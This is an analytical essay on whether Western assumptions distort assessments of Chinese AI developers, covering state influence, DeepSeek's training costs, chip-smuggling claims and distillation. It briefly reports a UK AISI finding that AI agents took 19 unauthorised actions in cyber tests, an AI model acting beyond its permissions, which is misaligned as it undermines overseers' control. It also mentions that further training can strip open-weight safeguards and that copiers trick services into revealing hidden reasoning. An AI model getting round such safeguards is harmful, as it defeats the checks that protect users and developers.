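# Whether Western Assumptions Distort Assessments of Chinese AI Developers

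## The dispute and how it can be tested

In February 2026, people in China's AI industry told the South China Morning Post that their companies were managing AI risks in their own way and that outsiders should not judge them through a Western lens. Malaysia's The Star reprinted the report as *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism*. By then the judgements had practical consequences. More than ten countries, including the United States, Italy and India, had banned or restricted the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, according to tech360.tv's *Chinese AI Companies Defend Their Safety Practices Amid Western Criticism*.

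Others have since made the complaint in stronger terms. Dong (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, gives the most careful version in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, arguing that those who classify models as dangerous rely mostly on standards that American institutions wrote for American products. Dong thinks terms such as "frontier threshold" now also serve as industrial policy and give export controls "a respectable name". China Daily, a state newspaper, makes the complaint more bluntly in *Dividing AI into 'virtuous' West, 'sinister' others risky algorithm* (2026). When Dario Amodei, who runs the American developer Anthropic, described AI as a race between democratic and authoritarian regimes, China's Foreign Ministry responded with a sharp rebuke. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, concludes that Beijing wants an equal role when countries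 set the standards.

Not everyone inside the Chinese industry agrees with the complaint. Tu Jinhao, an 18-year-old who had been an intern at DeepSeek, told the podcast 十字路口Crossing, in *他看到的未来,和我们有什么不一样?* (2026), that foreign companies, above all Anthropic, do more work on the safety and values of their models. Chinese companies are still catching up, he said, and their computing power goes into training. (tech360.tv promotes him to "former researcher". His remark is a young insider's impression and no more than that, but it does show that the criticism is not a purely foreign one.)

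The phrase "Western lens" covers two different objections. The factual objection is that the assessor has a mistaken picture of China and therefore misjudges a company's abilities, motives or conduct. The objection about standards is that the assessor describes the company correctly but judges it by standards China had no part in setting. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, illustrates how such standards differ. The White House's 2022 AI Bill of Rights and the European Union's AI Act treat AI as a threat to people's rights, whereas China's founding strategy document on AI treats it as a project of national industrialisation. Someone who searches the Chinese strategy for the concerns found in the European law may underestimate Chinese caution.

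Evidence can in principle settle the factual objection, but it cannot fully settle the objection about standards, because some of that disagreement is real. In 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China issued AI safety standards which, according to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), define safety to include the Communist Party's control of information. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security", so people can agree on the word but mean different things by it. Still, much of what assessors measure has little to do with culture. A model that can write working attack code will write it for whoever runs it, and Dong accepts that the most capable models pose genuine cyber, biological and chemical risks.

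### Who judges, and what they judge

Outsiders judge how capable Chinese developers' models are, what incentives drive the companies, and how seriously they take safety. The United States runs its own tests through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, and Britain does so through its AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Other official bodies study strategy, including the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The commission's *Two Loops* (2026) opens with two countries "locked in a contest" that will shape the balance of power for decades. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit, grades AI companies in a regular index, and think tanks compare the companies' written promises.

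Competitors and the press also judge Chinese developers. In February 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another; a news digest from the Hoover Institution (2026) lists the coverage. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, presents safety as something China's AI industry finds harder and harder "to treat as a sideshow", which presupposes that the industry has done so until now.

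The label "Western" implies more agreement than exists, since some of the sharpest critics of Western assessments are themselves Western. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the American think tank New America, addressed the matter in a Financial Times article, which the newspaper Al Bayan published in Arabic under a title that translates as *What the West has not understood about AI safety in China* (2026). In *How China Thinks About AI*, the American journalist Thompson (2026) describes clever people in the AI industry who say they are no experts on China, then defend an American strategy that depends on what China will do. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) calls the story of a race to human-level AI "powerful, yet misleading".

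An assessor's nationality is a poor guide to their assessment, since some Westerners also think that talk of deep difference goes too far. The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, the introduction to an interview with the head of a Beijing safety organisation, finds the same architectures, training techniques and rush to build data centres in both countries, and calls the differences "comparatively subtle".

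### The companies and their models

Four Chinese developers come up again and again:

- DeepSeek is a startup in Hangzhou whose V3 model powered the app that overtook ChatGPT as the top-rated free app in Apple's US store, as Malay Mail (2026) recounts, and whose R1 model followed soon after V3.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen models, which according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* have overtaken Meta's Llama in popularity.
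- Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, makes the Kimi models, the largest of which, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, as reported in South China Morning Post's *What a visit to China’s AI labs reveals* (2026).
- Z.ai, which developers from Tsinghua University founded as Zhipu AI, makes the GLM models and took its new English name in 2025, as Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26* notes.

All four publish open-weight models. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. Anyone with enough computing power can download an open-weight model's weights, run the model and alter it, whereas users can reach a closed model only through the developer's app or paid interface.

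The distinction matters for safety because developers build safeguards in two places. Model-level safeguards are refusals that the developer trains into the model, such as declining a request for help with a weapon. System-level safeguards are the filters and monitoring that a host adds around the model, such as a second program that reads each request and blocks suspicious ones. A closed model's developer controls both. When someone downloads an open-weight model, the developer's filters don't come with it, and further training can weaken the refusals. Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, sees the spread of Chinese open-weight models as showing the limits of any approach that leaves safeguards to the developer.

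Dai Jiarun, an assistant professor at Fudan University who co-founded a safety laboratory there, told the South China Morning Post that a model's capabilities, its running costs and the access people give it matter more than whether it is open. He said that large open-weight models need expensive machines and that criminals can misuse closed models through their paid interfaces. His point about cost is fair for a model as large as Kimi K3, but it is weaker for small models or well-funded attackers.

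### How an assessment goes wrong

Mirror-imaging is intelligence analysts' term for the mistake of assuming that the other side will do what their own side would do in its place. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), which grew out of articles for the CIA's own staff, gives the standard account. Analysts fall back on this assumption when they do not know how the other side thinks. Heuer gives the example of South Africa in 1977. American agencies had evidence of what looked like a nuclear test site, but many analysts, especially those who knew least about the country, dismissed it because they could think of no enemy on whom Pretoria could usefully drop a bomb. Analysts made a similar mistake about India, whose new government had promised in its election campaign to add nuclear weapons to the country's arsenal. Most American analysts took this for campaign talk and trusted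 sanctions and diplomacy to prevent it, but India tested in 1998.

The same error can occur with AI when people use the same term to mean different things. An American who hears a Chinese official speak of artificial general intelligence (AGI) may picture software that rapidly improves itself. But according to ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Chinese thinking tends towards a human-level intelligence that has to learn from the physical world.

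Heuer also describes the opposite error, which the complaint about Western assumptions leaves out: analysts can absorb the outlook of the country they study. When Soviet and Chinese troops clashed on their border in 1969, the CIA's Soviet specialists found the Chinese provocative, while its China specialists blamed Russian arrogance. A researcher who has spent years among Chinese developers can develop the same kind of bias, so deferring to whoever knows China best does not fully correct the problem.

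A second error is to treat a country's companies as one actor. Sentences that begin "China is doing" encourage this error because they can present one startup's decision as national policy. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes Chinese companies as constrained by the party-state but not fully driven by it. Heuer's chapter *Improving Intelligence Analysis* adds that even a single government's actions may result from bargaining between semi-independent offices or from confusion. We should not expect rival firms to be more unified than a government.

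Comparisons of AI companies can also mislead because they often rely on published documents, which are much easier to collect than facts about conduct. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises that AI companies made at a summit in 2024, at the summit itself. A count of those signatures makes the Chinese industry look almost absent. But Carnegie also pointed to a separate set of Chinese commitments in similar language, on testing for severe threats and on openness about what models can and cannot do. Including these commitments makes the Chinese industry look better, but neither set shows what engineers do before a release. It is therefore a mistake to credit a company for making such promises or to mark it down for not making them.

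Some tests also treat unlike things as alike. If an evaluator tests a closed model through its paid interface, with the host's filters switched on, and a downloaded open-weight model with no added safeguards, the first result reflects the model and its safeguards together, while the second reflects the model alone. Whether that is unfair depends on the question. The comparison is a bad way to find out which developer trained the better refusals, but a good way to find out what a malicious user can get. Capability tests have a similar problem with elicitation, the evaluators' term for the settings, prompts, tools and amount of text they allow a model to work with. A model tested under tighter limits will look weaker than it is.

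Finally, the assessor may have a stake in the result. OpenAI competes with the company it accused. American technology firms have also cited Chinese competition when arguing against restrictions at home. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recalls Mark Zuckerberg warning the Senate in 2018 that restrictions on facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University alleges, in East View Press' *AI for Good*, that American lobbying groups run smear campaigns to protect the market share of American firms. Chinese voices have stakes as well. Alibaba makes Qwen and owns the South China Morning Post, which published the complaint of February 2026. These interests don't make any of the claims false, but they are a reason to want a second opinion.

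### Three checks

The simplest way to test for a distorted judgement is to apply the same standard to a comparable developer outside China, matching open-weight models with open-weight models and young startups with young startups. Dong gives a useful example. In August 2026 UK AISI reported that AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, had taken 19 unauthorised actions during cyber tests. The agents ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. If the models had come from Hangzhou, readers might have been tempted to treat the episode as evidence about China. Heuer notes that people tend to attribute others' bad behaviour to character and their own to circumstances, and a comparison guards against that. If a Chinese and an American model both fail, the Chinese model has still failed, but the failure is not peculiar to China.

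Another test is whether a different evaluator agrees, preferably one with different loyalties, and China has several. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in 2025, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, reports on its own independent monitoring in *AI Safety in China*. If an American agency and a Chinese institute find the same weakness, Western assumptions are unlikely to explain it. The check is weaker when both use the same public test, since they will share its flaws. It is also limited because CAICT publishes most of its results without naming the models.

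The third check is to see whether later events support the judgement. Heuer recommends this to intelligence agencies but warns that one right or wrong call proves little, and that only a series of them shows whether the analyst's picture of a country is accurate. The check works best on numerical estimates. If someone estimates that Chinese models are eight months behind, the next few releases will test the estimate. Claims about motive are much harder to check because people often word them loosely enough to fit any outcome. Safety warnings are hard to check for a different reason. A developer that heeds a warning may prevent the accident that would have proved it right, and a year without an accident is weak evidence about a danger that was never likely to appear in any given year.

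## How far the Chinese state directs the developers

A Chinese AI developer's size and whether it publishes its models' weights do not reliably show how close it is to the state. People who write about Chinese AI often sort developers into big companies close to the government and small independent startups that publish their weights. That division is not a safe basis for expecting Alibaba to do as officials wish or DeepSeek to act as it pleases.

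Most of what follows comes from two American publications. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, assesses Chinese AI as a security threat. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025), from Stanford University, surveys China's open-weight developers.

| Developer | Origin | Where its money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | E-commerce and cloud computing group | Public shareholders, online shopping, cloud services |
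| Tencent | Messaging and gaming company | Its own platforms |
| Baidu | Search company | Its own platforms |
| ByteDance | Social media company | Its own platforms |
| Huawei | Telecoms equipment maker | Equipment and cloud services |
| DeepSeek | Offshoot of the hedge fund High-Flyer | The fund and its founder, joined in 2026 by outside investors |
| Moonshot AI | Startup with roots in Tsinghua University | Private investors, including Alibaba and Tencent |
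| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Startup from Tsinghua University | State and private investors, Hong Kong shareholders, state-owned customers |
| MiniMax | Startup | Investors, including Hong Kong shareholders |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, Beijing Academy of AI | Research laboratories | Largely public research money |

Openness does not separate these groups, since Meinhardt and colleagues count every company in the table, and the Beijing Academy, among the developers that pursue open models. Even Baidu, whose chief executive had been one of China's loudest advocates of closed models, released the weights of Ernie 4.5 in June 2025. The startups are also not very independent of the giants, since Alibaba and Tencent have both invested in Moonshot and Z.ai. Z.ai, a startup that publishes its weights, is the company with the most visible ties to the state.

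### Owners and votes

Alibaba is a listed private-sector company, worth about $380 billion in December 2025, that offers its models to businesses and governments. Its ownership is weak evidence of how much it has to heed officials, because the Chinese government can discipline companies it does not own, as it did in the campaign against technology platforms that began in late 2020.

The state is both an investor in Z.ai and a customer. Two Tsinghua professors, Tang Jie and Li Juanzi, founded the company in 2019, according to Caproasia's *China $119 Billion Hong Kong-Listed Artificial Intelligence Startup Zhipu AI* (2026). In April 2025 the founders and their allies controlled about 37% of the votes, Digitimes reported, and state funds had invested alongside technology companies. Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and raised about HK$4.35 billion, according to its lawyers, Linklaters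 (2026). Eleven investors who had committed in advance, including the insurer Taikang Life, took nearly 70% of the shares on offer, according to Caixin Global's *Zhipu AI seeks up to 640 million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025). The company was worth $7.4 billion after its first day of trading, according to Yicai Global's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut*, and $119 billion by late June.

Z.ai's sales may give the state more influence over it than its shareholders do. Remler writes that the company gets much of its revenue from state-owned enterprises, but gives no percentage. Its revenue was still small in the first half of 2025, at 190 million (presumably yuan), according to the investor site Webull, which cites the prospectus. A few large state customers can have a lot of influence over a business of that size, even if the founders hold the votes.

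DeepSeek's ownership changed more than any other developer's. Meinhardt and colleagues found that it had achieved its early success with little or no direct state support. Premier Li Qiang invited its founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a government symposium only after the V3 model had drawn wide attention. In June 2026, DeepSeek raised about 51 billion yuan in its first funding round, including about 20 billion from Liang himself. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) described the round as strengthening Liang's control. A second round in October raised 105.5 billion yuan, or almost $16 billion.

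State investors supplied 2% of DeepSeek's first funding round and 27% of its second, or about 19% of the total, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*, as relayed by the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi. The telecoms operators China Mobile and China Telecom took part, along with the insurer China Life. The jump from 2% to 27% alone could easily lead someone to conclude that the state is buying DeepSeek.

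The terms of the deal suggest otherwise. The new investors hold their shares through a partnership that owns 17.3% of DeepSeek, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). They have no votes, according to 郑's *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (2026), and Liang owns 99% of the company that manages the partnership. China Mobile contributed 7.65% of the partnership's capital, equivalent to about 1.3% of DeepSeek. Together, the state investors in the second round hold a little under 5% of DeepSeek, assuming all their money went through the partnership.

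DeepSeek also chose its investors, which is hard to reconcile with a state takeover. People close to the deal told 杨 (*DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, 2026) that the company vetted investors, turned at least one away, shared little information and left almost no room to negotiate. One state investor stayed out because its own rules barred it from joining such a structure.

The one exception is the national AI investment fund, which put about 980 million yuan into the first round, but not into the partnership that Liang manages, so its rights may differ from those of the other investors. Investors can also have influence without votes. DeepSeek has hired Citic Securities, one of its state-backed investors, to prepare a listing in Shanghai, 郑 reports. The state now has more points of contact with DeepSeek than it had a year ago, but it is not known whether officials use them to steer its research.

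### Influence without ownership

The best-documented subsidies come from local governments, and Qian lists them in *China's AI Landscape*, an analysis of more than 6,000 official filings. Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its top reward for registering a model from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. Hangzhou offers 50 million yuan for a large general-purpose model. Dozens of other cities pay smaller sums, and several governments offer vouchers for computing time. Such money can affect where a young company rents its offices, and Qian suspects that some firms register models mainly to collect it. It has little influence on DeepSeek today, because Hangzhou's 50 million yuan would amount to about 0.05% of the company's second funding round.

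Central government does more through infrastructure. Kong and Li (2026), in *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”*, describe a national computing network and a programme called "East Data, West Computing". The draft survey *China's AI Policies* adds that Beijing channels investment through state-owned enterprises. These sources establish that the state pays for data centres and research, but not how much of the computing power goes to DeepSeek or Moonshot, or on what conditions. The claim that officials steer these companies by rationing computing power therefore remains an inference.

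Licensing gives officials more direct control. Since 2023, developers have had to file any generative AI model meant for the public with regulators before launch, a process that usually takes two to five months. According to Remler, the rules also give the authorities access to training data and model parameters. The state can therefore keep a product off the Chinese market, and it uses this power mainly to control content. The filing system is a clumsy way to direct research because it records families of models and mostly misses later versions. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for example, appear as a single entry. The system does not cover overseas services, internal company tools or military work.

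Western warnings about Chinese technology rely most heavily on the National Intelligence Law of 2017. It obliges all organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts", in the translation that Remler quotes. The duty applies to startups and giants alike, whoever owns them, which is one more reason to distrust the two camps. Remler concludes that no Chinese company has the legal basis or the political space to refuse a request. He bases this on the nature of one-party rule rather than on a case in which a developer complied, and there is no public record of how agencies use the law on AI developers. Such cases would probably stay secret, so their absence from the public record offers little reassurance.

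The law matters most where a company holds data the state might want, such as users' conversations with its app. Remler points out that the leading Chinese developers state in their terms that they will comply with lawful government requests, which nobody can challenge in an independent court. American authorities can also compel companies to hand over data, but the companies can challenge the demands in court. If a bank instead downloads Qwen and runs it on its own machines, Alibaba has no conversations to hand over, and Remler accepts that data does not flow to China in that case.

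A less famous rule, from 2021, may be more useful to an intelligence service. It requires companies in China that find a security flaw in a network product to report it to the authorities before publishing it, which gives the state early knowledge of flaws in Chinese software. Remler expects the same to happen with flaws in AI models. This is plausible, but it is again an inference.

The evidence on travel and investment is thinner. Meinhardt and colleagues mention reports that some DeepSeek executives are under travel restrictions. If these are accurate, the government considers certain staff too valuable to let go abroad freely, but the restrictions don't show what it asks them to build. The investors named in DeepSeek's second round are Chinese companies and funds, which could reflect Beijing's wishes, American rules on investing in China or Liang's own preference.

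Public bodies also influence developers as customers. By March 2025, at least 72 local government agencies had built versions of DeepSeek's models into their systems. Remler cites an analysis of the Chinese army's procurement records by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which found growing use of models from Alibaba and DeepSeek, some of it for intelligence work. Beihang University, which does research for the army, has filed patents for using DeepSeek to improve decisions by drone swarms.

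The Chinese military's use of these models doesn't show that their developers helped, since anyone can download the weights without asking. Remler cites another figure from the same analysis, that 70% of the organisations that won AI-related military contracts in 2023 and 2024 were newer suppliers that reported no state ownership. To Remler, this suggests that AI developers are increasingly involved in "military-civil fusion", the policy of making civilian technology available to the army. But the figure covers AI suppliers of every kind and doesn't show that DeepSeek or Alibaba won any of the contracts.

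### Alleged military ties

The US government has gone further and put several developers on lists. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added Z.ai to its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to the firms on it. According to eWeek's *Zhipu Leads China’s ‘AI Tigers’ With Hong Kong IPO*, officials alleged that the company was working with China's military, and the listing has limited its access to American technology and suppliers.

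The Pentagon keeps a list, known as the 1260H list, of companies that it says support the Chinese military. The June 2026 version includes 188 companies, with Alibaba and Baidu among the additions (Stan, 2026, *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies*). Huawei is also on it (RTTNews, 2026, *US Adds Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei And BYD To List Of Firms*), and the Pentagon had already listed Tencent the year before. Listed companies face no direct sanctions but can lose Pentagon business, and from 2027 the limits should extend to purchases through other suppliers (*China's Alibaba wins court ruling over Pentagon ban*, 2026).

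Alibaba and Baidu, both new to the Pentagon's list of military-related firms, reject their inclusion. Alibaba stated that it is "not a Chinese military company nor part of any military-civil fusion strategy", and Baidu said there was no credible justification for including it, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Alibaba, Baidu reject 'baseless' Pentagon list of military-related firms*, 2026). Alibaba also sued, arguing that the Pentagon labelled it without evidence (Dang, *Alibaba sues Pentagon over China military blacklist*, 2026).

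In October a federal judge in California temporarily blocked a rule that shut companies out of Pentagon contracts if their lobbyists also worked for Alibaba, according to Morningstar's *Alibaba Scores U.S. Legal Win in Pentagon Lobbying Ban Challenge* (2026). The ruling did not decide whether Alibaba belongs on the Pentagon's list. A listing is a government accusation that needs evidence like any other, and companies have challenged theirs successfully before. The phone maker Xiaomi and a maker of chip equipment both got their names removed by suing, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

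Remler reports that CyberCX, an Australian security firm, says it traced a network of thousands of social media accounts aimed at American audiences to a researcher at Z.ai. If CyberCX is right, one employee ran an influence operation, but that would not show that Z.ai knew about it or that the state asked for it.

If military use makes a developer a military company, the label fits Anthropic better than DeepSeek. During the 2026 war in Iran, Anthropic's Claude models reportedly helped the US military pick targets, more than 1,000 of which it struck within the first day. Remler cites this as a preview of what Chinese models might do for the Chinese army. DeepSeek's known military uses are documented in procurement records and a university's patents.

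Close work between AI companies and the armed forces is therefore not unique to China, though the Pentagon still has good reason to care whose army benefits. The difference lies in whether companies can refuse. Alibaba sued the American government in an American court and won at the first stage. Remler's case rests on the claim that a Chinese company could not resist its own government in the same way, and neither Alibaba's denial nor DeepSeek's share register rebuts that claim.

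### Whether the risk needs orders from Beijing

In *Red Lines*, Remler argues that Chinese AI can serve the Communist Party in two ways, but does not claim that officials dictate what each developer builds. The state can use the models itself, for instance in weapons, surveillance or propaganda. The Party can also benefit when the models spread, because foreign companies that build products on them take on their political slant and security weaknesses, and come to depend on them in a way that Beijing could exploit. Remler writes that this second process works "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". If so, evidence that DeepSeek is independent would do little to show that its models are safe to use.

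Qian, who works at the Oxford China Policy Lab, instead finds that private companies have led both the development and the use of generative AI since 2023, based on filings up to November 2025. State-owned firms are a distant second, with China Telecom having registered five models and China Mobile three. Five provinces account for more than 80% of the activity, which Qian attributes partly to competition between local governments for companies and prestige. Nesta's *Promoting nationally acting locally* had also argued that local governments were important after Beijing's 2017 national AI plan, and Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* had already used the same registry to study the industry.

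A count of filings gives a hospital's chatbot the same weight as the whole DeepSeek family, and it leaves out the military work that worries Remler most. But at the frontier, Remler's own selection supports Qian. The seven developers that *Red Lines* identifies as China's leaders are Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Z.ai, and none of them is a state-owned enterprise or government laboratory.

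The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests, since Qian describes who takes the initiative and Remler describes who could step in. As the campaign of 2020 showed, a government can leave companies to compete for years and still be able to call on any of them. There is little support for the idea that the state directs developers day to day, and an assessor who reads each new model as a move by Beijing makes the single-actor mistake. But Chinese law and recent history do support the claim that the state could demand a developer's help.

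Hardly anything could count against Remler's wider argument. Remler sees a danger when Beijing directs a company, but also when Beijing leaves the company alone and its models become popular, because their spread "extends the party's reach". The argument therefore can't help anyone tell a company that works for the state from one that merely sells a good product.

Weak safeguards would still be a danger if the same model came from another country. Remler concedes that further training can also undo the safeguards of American open-weight models, but argues that Chinese models start out with weaker ones. The political slant would mostly disappear, because it comes from Chinese regulations that require models to reflect "socialist core values." Since this is a standing rule, the state does not need to issue a new order. The state's access to data that users send to a Chinese service would also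 mostly disappear.

Any country that relies on foreign software runs some risk, and the risk grows if the supplier's government can force the supplier to cut off service or tamper with updates. Beijing could plausibly force Alibaba to do this to a company that rents a model from its cloud. It would have much less power over a company that has already downloaded the weights, although that company may still want the next version.

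## How two surprising releases were explained: DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Both models came closer to the best American ones than most observers had expected. Each time, prominent Americans soon offered explanations that gave little credit to Chinese engineering: DeepSeek had lied about its costs, the companies had smuggled chips, or they had copied American models. These explanations may be true, but they also let someone who thought Chinese developers were far behind keep thinking so, which is a reason to check them as carefully as the developers' own claims.

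### Expectations before R1

In April 2024 Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, told a podcast that China was possibly two years behind the United States in AI. A month later Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, put the American lead at two or three years, which he called an eternity in his field. In July DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer that people often spoke of a gap of one or two years, but he thought the real gap was between originality and imitation. Two of these three men lead Chinese companies, so the belief in a long lag was not confined to the West.

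Schmidt changed his mind before R1 appeared. In December 2024 he told the American broadcaster ABC that China had caught up over the previous six months. There were public signs of this by then, including the preview of R1 that DeepSeek had put online in November. On 26 December DeepSeek published V3, the model on which it built R1.

Financial markets took another month to react. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI had released the first well-known model of this kind, o1, in September 2024, and R1 roughly matched it on tests of mathematics and programming. On 27 January Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, lost 17% of its value, or almost $600 billion, the largest one-day loss by any American company until then. Investors feared that if a model this good cost less than $6 million, AI companies would need far fewer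 chips. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry.

### What $5.576 million paid for

The figure comes from the technical report that DeepSeek published with V3, a month before the panic. DeepSeek multiplied the number of chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) by an assumed rental price. It counted 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. It added 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer documents and 5,000 for the final tuning. The total is about 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chip, or $5.576 million at $2 an hour. The work would take about 57 days on the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek reported using.

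The 2.664 million chip-hours DeepSeek reported for pretraining V3 is a plausible figure that doesn't require fraud to explain. Training usually takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pretraining needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. To finish in the reported time, each chip had to perform roughly 340 trillion operations per second. An H800 can in theory perform nearly 2,000 trillion at the low precision DeepSeek mostly used, about six times what was needed.

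The V3 report states that its training cost figure covers only the final training run and excludes earlier research and trial runs. The figure also excludes salaries, the purchase of the chips and the extra training that turned V3 into R1.

Outsiders soon estimated DeepSeek's wider spending. At the end of January 2025, SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated that DeepSeek and its parent fund had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the same generation. It put the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of running them at $944 million. In his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei of Anthropic valued 50,000 such chips at around $1 billion. He took the number of chips from published reports, so the two estimates are not independent.

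The cost of training another model is a better comparison for V3's training run than a fund's whole fleet of machines. Amodei disclosed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from mid-2024, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He wrote that the cost of a given level of ability had been falling about fourfold each year, so a model three or four times cheaper was to be expected by the turn of the year. By that account, V3 was roughly on trend. Amodei had reasons to play the model down, since his company competes with DeepSeek and his essay argues for tighter chip controls. But his figure is also evidence against the popular story that American companies spent billions on what DeepSeek did for six million dollars.

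In September 2025, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper by Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, which supplied the missing cost of turning V3 into R1. This took another 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same rental rate, including $202,000 for an experimental version called R1-Zero, $10,000 for preparing examples and $82,000 for R1 proper. The final runs for V3 and R1 together cost about $5.87 million. January's headlines had attached V3's cost to R1, but that figure was only about 5% below the total for both. Some headlines in September made a much larger mistake by giving $294,000 as the price of the whole model.

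The investors who sold Nvidia shares mistook the figure for DeepSeek's entire budget and thought the model had been extraordinarily cheap to develop. Palmer Luckey, an American defence entrepreneur, read the figure the same way, but he called it bogus and alleged that a Chinese hedge fund was using it to hurt American startups. American developers seldom publish the cost of a final training run, so readers compared DeepSeek's figure with American companies' total spending. A French startup's figure could have caused the same confusion, though probably with fewer accusations of deceit.

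### Whether R1 needed forbidden chips

Alexandr Wang, who then ran the American data company Scale AI, told CNBC on 23 January 2025 that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100 chips. He said DeepSeek could not discuss them because of American export controls. He gave no source. The United States had barred sales of the H100, the unrestricted version of the H800, to China since 2022.

Only about 10,000 of the 50,000 chips in SemiAnalysis's figure were H100s, so it does not confirm the earlier claim. The rest were H800s and H20s, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market and could legally sell there, the H800 until October 2023 and the H20 throughout 2024. High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent fund, had also bought about 10,000 older A100 chips before the controls began. DeepSeek acknowledged in the material accompanying the *Nature* paper that it had used A100s for preparatory experiments.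 Such a stockpile is legal and explains much of what outsiders found suspicious.

Some evidence links DeepSeek to chip smuggling, but it is thin. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips, and press reports connected the case to DeepSeek. In June an unnamed senior American official alleged to Reuters that DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in South-East Asia to evade US export controls. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, but Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, so its statement is not conclusive.

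V3's design is more informative. The H800's main handicap is that it exchanges data with neighbouring chips more slowly than an H100 does. DeepSeek's engineers worked hard to limit that traffic, and even reserved part of each chip to manage it. The technology writer Ben Thompson argued at the time that this made sense only for a company confined to H800s. His argument isn't proof, because DeepSeek could have used better chips for other experiments. Still, chips that DeepSeek could have bought legally were easily enough for the reported training run, so smuggling isn't needed to explain R1.

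### How one model learns from another

OpenAI raised the other explanation within days, telling the Financial Times in late January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, called the evidence substantial, but OpenAI did not publish it.

"Distillation" has two senses, as RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* explains. In the original technique, a small "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" gives to every possible next token. If the teacher gives "doctor" 60% and "nurse" 30%, the student learns both numbers. This requires access to the teacher's internal calculations, which the owner of a closed model does not provide. When American officials accuse a Chinese company of distilling Claude or ChatGPT, they are using the word in its looser, everyday sense. They mean that the company put questions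 to the model and trained its own model on the written answers. Developers everywhere use distillation in some form, mostly with teachers they own or may freely use, and Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes it as widespread in the training of the year's leading models.

Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who has built open models, says in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that copied answers help most in supervised fine-tuning. In this early stage after pretraining, the model learns to imitate good examples. Copied answers can get a model started in a field it does not yet know, such as research-level physics. They are most useful if they include the teacher model's reasoning, but American companies normally hide that reasoning, so the copier has to trick the service into revealing it.

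After this, the developer still has to filter and extend the examples and put the model through extensive reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many problems and training strengthens whatever produced correct answers. Lambert argues that distillation matters less as this later stage has grown. He adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that small, surprising models sometimes work better.

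A developer that copies another model's answers still needs a large pretrained model to train on them, and the chips, architecture and engineering to train that model. The copying model also has trouble learning skills that the answers don't demonstrate. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* uses this second point against Moonshot. K3 is much weaker at cyberattacks than at ordinary programming, and Anthropic blocks Claude from answering advanced cyberattack requests. This gap would be expected if Moonshot had copied Claude, but also if it had concentrated on the programming tasks its customers pay for, so it is only weak evidence of copying.

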